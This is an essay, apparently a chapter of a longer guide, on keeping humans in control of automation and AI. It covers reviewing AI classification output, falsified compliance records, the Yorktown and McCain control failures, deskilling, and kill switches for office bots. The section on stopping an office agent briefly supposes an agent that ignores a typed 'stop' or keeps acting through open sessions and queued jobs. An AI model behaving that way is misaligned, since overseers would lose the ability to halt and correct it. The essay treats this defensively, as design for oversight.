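DoD could therefore let the software keep or raise markings, and later check a sample of those decisions itself, but require a person's approval before releasing any page because the software lowered its marking. If the software proposed releasing 5% of the backlog, approvers would have seven million pages to read. At a minute each, that would take 58 person-years, which is a lot of work but feasible for a medium-sized office. Wallin thinks most of the information isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to be worrying, so approvers could spend less time on old canteen menus and more on weapons tests.

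An adversary can work out a secret from several pages that are each harmless, which Wallin calls the "aggregate" effect. Neither approval nor sampling would prevent this, because a reader who sees one page at a time will correctly pass each one. To catch the problem, the reader would need to know what DoD has already released on the subject, and software that searches for related pages might help more than a second reader would.

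The memo's longer-term plan carries a greater risk that later checks will miss errors. If the pilot succeeds, the system is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, the first rulings that a type of information needs protection. Staff follow those rulings when they mark other documents, so an error in one could spread to thousands of documents. A reviewer who compared those documents with the reference would miss the error because they would match. Reviewers would sometimes have to ask the official who made the decision, or read the reasons the official gave at the time.

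### When the record is false

Sampling and second readers can't help much if people sign for checks they haven't done. Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, found that this was routine in the US Army. The two Army War College researchers talked with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Many first insisted that they had never sent in a false report, then about 20 minutes later described how they did it. One captain recalled that a nine-man squad would have its smartest member take an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate.

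Wong and Gerras mainly blame the number of requirements. A 2002 study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012, inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete every task required to prepare for deployment. Units rarely had the option of reporting tasks as unfinished, so they reported them as complete. A planner with ten minutes for 1,000 jobs will be under the same pressure if her form has only a box marked "checked".

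One of their examples applies directly to second readers. The Army required officers to hold regular counselling sessions with their subordinates, and the subordinate, the officer and a more senior officer all had to sign that the sessions had taken place. The quarterly sessions hardly ever took place, yet the Army received tens of thousands of signed forms with invented dates each year. In the handbook's terms this is complete dependence, since everyone who signed knew that the others would too. Wong and Gerras also argue that it is easier to lie with a digital signature than to a superior in person.

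The discussions weren't a survey, so they can't show how many reports were false, and people in a group may compete to tell the best story. But Army staff in the Pentagon, who received the reports, independently told the researchers that they didn't believe them, and one said, "We don't trust our compliance data."

Associated Press' *Nuclear sub crew faked its inspection records* (2007) reported a preliminary finding that sailors on the Navy submarine USS *Hampton* had skipped daily checks of the chemistry and radioactivity of the reactor's water for more than a month and falsified records to hide it. Other members of the squadron discovered the lapse in a routine examination near the end of the boat's deployment (Los Angeles Times, 2007). In a later report, the Navy traced falsified tests back to November 2006, about ten months before the discovery (Fox News, *11 aboard Navy sub disciplined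 for fraud, cheating*). The Navy disciplined 11 people and removed the captain and the chief engineer. It found no damage to the reactor core.

The *Hampton* is one boat, and submariners regard the incident as a disgrace, so it is weak evidence of how common false logs are. But the pressure that Wong and Gerras describe does exist in the fleet. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) found that unfilled posts and training problems make it hard for sailors to complete required maintenance, though it examined their capacity to do the work, not their honesty.

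To allow for false entries, Navy maintenance inspectors have long multiplied the share of scheduled work a crew records as done by the share of those records they judge to be true. If a crew records 95% of its jobs as done but only three quarters of those records are judged true, its score is 71%, below the pass mark of 75%. An office could score its reviews of AI output the same way, by sampling items marked "checked" and looking for evidence that the reviewer opened the source documents.

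Automation removes one reason for false records, because a program that logs its own actions doesn't have to pass an inspection, but it also makes false records easier to write. One captain told Wong and Gerras that he reused old slides for new incidents when they were similar enough. A language model could write him a new and convincing account each time, leaving no copying for a reader to spot. False entries can also cause errors in other software. 3-M 365 uses machine learning to sort the reasons sailors give for missed maintenance, so if crews write "awaiting parts" when they were short of time, the fleet may buy parts it doesn't need.

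Wong and Gerras recommend reducing the number of requirements and having leaders accept reports of 85% compliance in some areas. The planner's form could, for example, let her write "read 165 of 1,000 jobs, and all 30 on firefighting equipment". Her superiors may not like it, but they would know which jobs nobody has read.

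## Stopping the automation and taking over

An accurate form shows which repair jobs nobody has read, but it doesn't give the planner a way to stop the program if she finds it ranking every pump wrongly. To stop it, she needs to know what state the system is in, and she needs a working control and enough time to use it. Once it stops, somebody has to be able to do the work by hand.

### How long does a takeover take?

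A person can prevent harm by taking over only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

People easily underestimate how long an operator needs to understand a process before taking it over. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote that operators who ran industrial plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation hasn't had that time, so he acts on very little information.

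Bainbridge therefore matched the response to the speed of the failure. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Otherwise, operators can take over if the process can run safely for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. A failure that causes damage within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She wrote that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. For failures that develop at speeds between these, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they no longer have to think about them.

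### The zero that stopped USS Yorktown

On 21 September 1997, the US Navy cruiser USS *Yorktown* lost propulsion off the coast of Virginia after somebody entered a zero in a database. It was the test ship for the Navy's Smart Ship programme, which used ordinary PCs to reduce the crew's work. Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998) reported that the computers had let the Navy cut the ship's crew by 10% and save more than $2.8 million a year.

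Vice Adm. Henry Giffin, who commanded the Atlantic Fleet's surface ships, described the failure in a memo the following month. The software tried to divide by zero and the database overflowed, which crashed all the consoles and remote terminals on the ship's network. The crew almost certainly noticed, but they had lost the consoles they normally used to control the engines.

Much of the rest is disputed. Route Fifty's *Navy: Calibration flaw crashed Yorktown LAN* (1998) reported that a petty officer typed the zero while calibrating a fuel valve, but Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998) blamed a systems administrator. Fleet officials said the ship was without propulsion for about two hours and 45 minutes and didn't need a tow. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who worked for the fleet, had described a longer failure.

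They also disagreed about the cause. Navy officials blamed human error, not the Windows NT operating system. DiGiorgio replied that even a $2.95 calculator keeps working after someone tries to divide by zero. Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998) reports that CAE, the Canadian company that designed the control system, said a newer version would have prevented the crash. CAE had an interest in recommending its newer product, but its statement also implies that the version on board lacked this protection.

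DiGiorgio has the better argument. People often mistype numbers, and one mistyped field shouldn't be able to stop a warship. The fleet's remedy was to train administrators to bypass a bad field and change the value. This would help them recover from the same mistake, but rejecting zeros on entry would prevent it. However, Giffin wrote that the system had caused no other propulsion failure since the Navy froze the software's configuration that May.

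An office may be unable to stop its automation if the only "stop" button is inside the program that has failed. The button should work through a separate system, and someone should test it while the main program is down.

### Three minutes and 19 seconds on USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The destroyer's steering gear was working, but the crew had lost track of which console controlled it.

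Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed the collision for the news organisation ProPublica. The destroyer's touchscreen system could pass control of steering and speed between consoles. It had raised alerts 63 times that August, mostly about the steering, and the crew had fixed most of them quickly. The captain, Cmdr. Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted the system in crowded waters. After another false alarm at about 4:35 a.m., he had the helmsman switch the steering to a backup manual mode.

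In the normal mode, sailors at both consoles have to press a button before steering passes from one to the other. The backup mode lets sailors at one console take control without anyone pressing a button at the other, so that sailors elsewhere can steer if an attack destroys the bridge. That makes sense in battle, but it removed a safeguard on this night.

At 5:19, Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, so he had another sailor take over the speed at the next console, the "lee helm". During the change, somebody unintentionally moved the steering there too. The helmsman had been holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder against the current, according to Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. Without that rudder, the ship began to turn left, and his wheel had no effect.

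The change had also unlinked the throttles of the two propeller shafts. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft, and the uneven thrust turned the ship faster towards the tanker.

| Time | Seconds since the first report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | 0 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering |
| 5:23:01 | 142 | A sailor at the station in the stern takes control |
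| Seconds later | – | A sailor on the bridge takes it back by mistake |
| 5:23:27 | 168 | The stern station regains control |
| 5:23:58 | 199 | The tanker hits the destroyer |

The helmsman noticed the problem quickly and could have corrected it with one press of a large red button at his console. In findings that PassageMaker reproduces, the NTSB concluded that doing so when he first reported the problem would have restored control and probably avoided the collision. But many of the crew believed the button sent control to the stern, when it actually gave control to the station where it was pressed. Because of this misunderstanding, a sailor on the bridge who was trying to help the stern station took steering control away from it.

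The NTSB found that the design of the touchscreens made such mistakes more likely. Each console showed who had the steering, but in a small box with text only slightly larger than ordinary print. The written procedures on the bridge didn't explain how to transfer control. The chief petty officer responsible for training the helmsmen had received no more than an hour's instruction himself. Several of the sailors on watch had come from a ship with "significantly different" steering controls, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

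The NTSB also found that sailors on the bridge, particularly the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued. Sanchez had rejected advice to call up extra crew for the approach because he wanted them to sleep another hour. The investigation can't show how much each of these problems contributed, since the crew faced all of them at once.

NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to the poor training and procedures. A Navy spokesman placed more blame on the crew, citing complacency and disregard for watchstanding rules. Sanchez and the chief both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

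The Navy had reason to fault Sanchez, who changed the controls while close to other ships, a decision the NTSB also criticised. Its case against the chief is weaker. He admitted he had cleared sailors who lacked proper training, but the Navy had hardly trained him either, and a manual on board was three years out of date.

### What the Navy changed

The Navy kept the touchscreen system and sent new instructions to every destroyer. Whenever captains used the system, they had to split steering and speed between two sailors, as Sanchez had done. From late 2018, they also had to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations. The NTSB recommended keeping the steering in a computer-assisted mode except in an emergency. This would preserve the safeguard Sanchez had switched off.

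The most visible change was the return of physical throttles. Rear Adm. Bill Galinis said in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) that they were probably the most common request when the Navy surveyed its crews. A Navy spokeswoman told Task & Purpose that anyone on the bridge can see immediately if the levers don't match. The levers should therefore help crews understand a mismatch faster, though they don't show which console controls the steering.

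Replacing controls across a fleet is slow. The Navy planned to refit 32 existing destroyers over about seven years. In May 2023, sailors from USS *Fitzgerald* practised with the new throttles in a laboratory in Philadelphia because their own ship didn't have them yet, according to DVIDS's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*. This was better than the order on the *McCain*, where the crew got the equipment before the training.

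### Does automation wear away the skill of its human backup?

Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, such as dealing with breakdowns. But operators who spend their days watching a machine get no practice at running the plant. An operator who takes over after months of this may overcorrect, and then can't easily tell whether the swings on the gauges come from the original fault or from the overcorrection. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something is wrong with the plant.

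Knowledge also fades, and classroom teaching doesn't replace using it. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. Operators at one plant apparently understood the problem and switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

Her paper is mainly an argument, and later measurements support some parts of it better than others. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising a failed instrument. This is a bad sign for offices, where nearly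 all of the work is mental.

Doctors who used AI provide more recent evidence. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the aid, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The decline is large, but the study wasn't a randomised trial, and differences in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of it.

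People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. The imaginary ship's current planner once ranked repairs by hand, but her successor may never have done so. In a randomised trial published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't, and they weren't significantly faster at the task. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who had it write the code. The trial covered one short session, so it can't show what happens over a career, but the result fits Bainbridge's worry about the next generation.

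### What drills can preserve

Practice slows this loss. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann compared 126 airline pilots flying a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience.

The frequency of drills matters too. Robert Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned hospital staff to practise resuscitation on a dummy every one, three, six or 12 months. After a year, 58% of the monthly group could do it excellently, compared with 26% of the three-month group and 15% of the annual group. These results may not apply to diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, because resuscitation is a short procedure with fixed steps.

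After the *Fitzgerald*'s collision in June 2017, the same summer as the *McCain*'s, the crew could no longer steer from the bridge. They steered the ship home from the stern station, an arrangement that the Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (2017) calls "not often used but frequently practiced". One sailor stood a 15-hour watch there. The comparison with the *McCain* isn't quite fair, because the *Fitzgerald*'s crew had hours instead of seconds to respond, and their ship was moving at 3 to 5 knots with tugs alongside.

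Bainbridge pointed out that drills can't simulate a fault nobody has thought of, so trainers have to teach general problem-solving as well as set responses. Her "final irony" was that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators almost never have to step in. When a command calculates the hours its software saves, it should subtract the hours its operators need to stay in practice.

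### A proposal for AI on destroyers

In July 2026, Babick, a retired naval officer, set out what a destroyer's executive officer should demand of AI on board by 2027. This is one person's view, and he offers no trials to support it. He also works for EdgeRunner, which develops AI that runs without a network connection, so he has an interest in his first demand.

His first demand is for AI that runs entirely on the ship's own hardware, because a satellite link may fail, an enemy may jam it, or the crew may stop transmitting to avoid giving away their position. His second is that the AI should show its sources and how uncertain it is, and fail "loudly enough that watch standers notice". He also wants crews who can work without AI, and warns of a "dependency trap" in which sailors stop performing once it is gone. He cites GPS as a precedent, because it eroded the fleet's skill at navigating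 by the stars within a generation.

Before installing any tool, Babick would ask what manual process exists if it fails, whether watchstanders have trained to work without it, and whether the crew still know how to do the work or that knowledge is now only in the tool. These are the right questions, but a busy crew can easily answer all of them by producing a binder and a training certificate, so turning the tool off for a day would be a more reliable test.

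Running the AI locally protects against a lost link but not against a faulty model. It could even make a faulty model harder to stop, because headquarters can't switch it off on a ship that is out of contact. The crew would need their own off switch and the authority to use it.

Babick also wants AI to remain an "augmentation layer", which helps the crew but isn't needed to get the work done. This is difficult if the Navy uses the software to save labour. Once the Navy has cut a crew by 10%, as on the *Yorktown*, the remaining sailors can't do all the old work by hand, however well they train.

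### Stopping an agent in an office

An office can usually stop its automation first and work out the problem later, which a destroyer in a shipping lane can't do. Suppose a bot updates 10,000 requisitions in an eight-hour day, or about 21 a minute, and a changed form makes every update wrong. A clerk notices after an hour, spends 30 minutes finding the cause and needs ten more to reach someone who can stop the bot. By then it has made about 2,080 wrong updates. If she has it stopped before looking for the cause, it makes about 1,460.

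A false alarm would delay the requisitions for half an hour, which usually does little harm. The clerk should therefore be able to stop the bot herself, on suspicion alone. Restarting it can require a second person's agreement.

The stop control has to cut off the agent's access, because the agent may ignore a typed "stop". Disabling its account may not be enough, because a session that is already open can remain valid until it expires, and orders waiting in a queue may go out under another program's account. An administrator should work out in advance how to end open sessions, hold the queue and cancel scheduled jobs, and should save the log before anyone restarts the software. If the agent runs on an officer's credentials, revoking them also locks out the officer, who may be needed to clean up.

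Stopping halfway through a task can cause harm. If an agent stops after marking a pump as safe to work on but before recording that the power is off, the record is wrong and dangerous. The system should either finish all of the linked changes or cancel them all, and a person should check the equipment itself before anyone works on it.

### Undoing a batch of changes

Restoring last night's backup would remove the bot's 1,460 wrong updates, but it would also erase everything else the office did that day. It is better to reverse only the bot's changes, using the old values in the log.

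Some of those records will have changed again since. If colleagues have edited 150 of them, restoring the old values would erase their edits. A reversal program should restore a record only if it still contains exactly what the bot wrote, and send the rest to a person. Reviewing 150 records at five minutes each would take 12.5 hours. The reversal is itself a bulk automated change, so someone should try it on a copy and check a sample before running it on the real records.

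### What can a stop control do once wrong data has spread?

Stopping the automation can prevent further errors at the source, but it can't remove the ones that other systems have already copied. Those systems may send the errors back. Many of them exchange records overnight, so a clerk who corrects a figure in the afternoon can find the wrong one there again the next morning.

The office therefore has to pause the links between systems before it corrects anything. It then has to find out which systems and people received the bad records and send each a list of the record numbers with the old and new values. A general warning that "some data may be incorrect" leaves every recipient to find the errors. If someone has already acted on the data, for example by cancelling a repair, a person has to ask them to reconsider, because a reversal program won't do that.

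Delaying the bot's updates makes this much easier. Suppose they wait an hour before going to other systems, and the stop control also freezes the waiting ones. If the clerk has the bot stopped 70 minutes after the fault began, only the updates from the first ten minutes have gone out, about 210 of the 1,460. But correct updates also arrive an hour late, which is fine for most requisitions but not when a ship about to sail urgently needs a part.

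### Keeping a manual procedure alive

When the bot is off, people have to process the requisitions themselves. At two minutes each, 10,000 a day would take 333 hours, or about 42 clerks. An office that automated the work to save staff won't have that many, so it can't follow a manual procedure that covers every requisition. The procedure should list which requisitions can't wait. If 200 a day are urgent, one clerk can process them in just under seven hours.

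She also needs access to the records and permission to change them, which an administrator may have removed when the bot took over the job. She needs the current form and the rules the bot was applying, in a version she can read without the bot. If nobody has updated the procedure since the office automated the work, it may confuse her as much as the red button confused the sailors on the *McCain*.

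The simplest way to find such problems is to switch the bot off for a morning each month and work through the urgent requisitions by hand. Clerks hired after the bot was introduced should take part. Someone should time how long the clerks take to stop the bot, find the urgent requisitions and process the first one correctly. The office can then compare that time with how long a ship can wait for the part.
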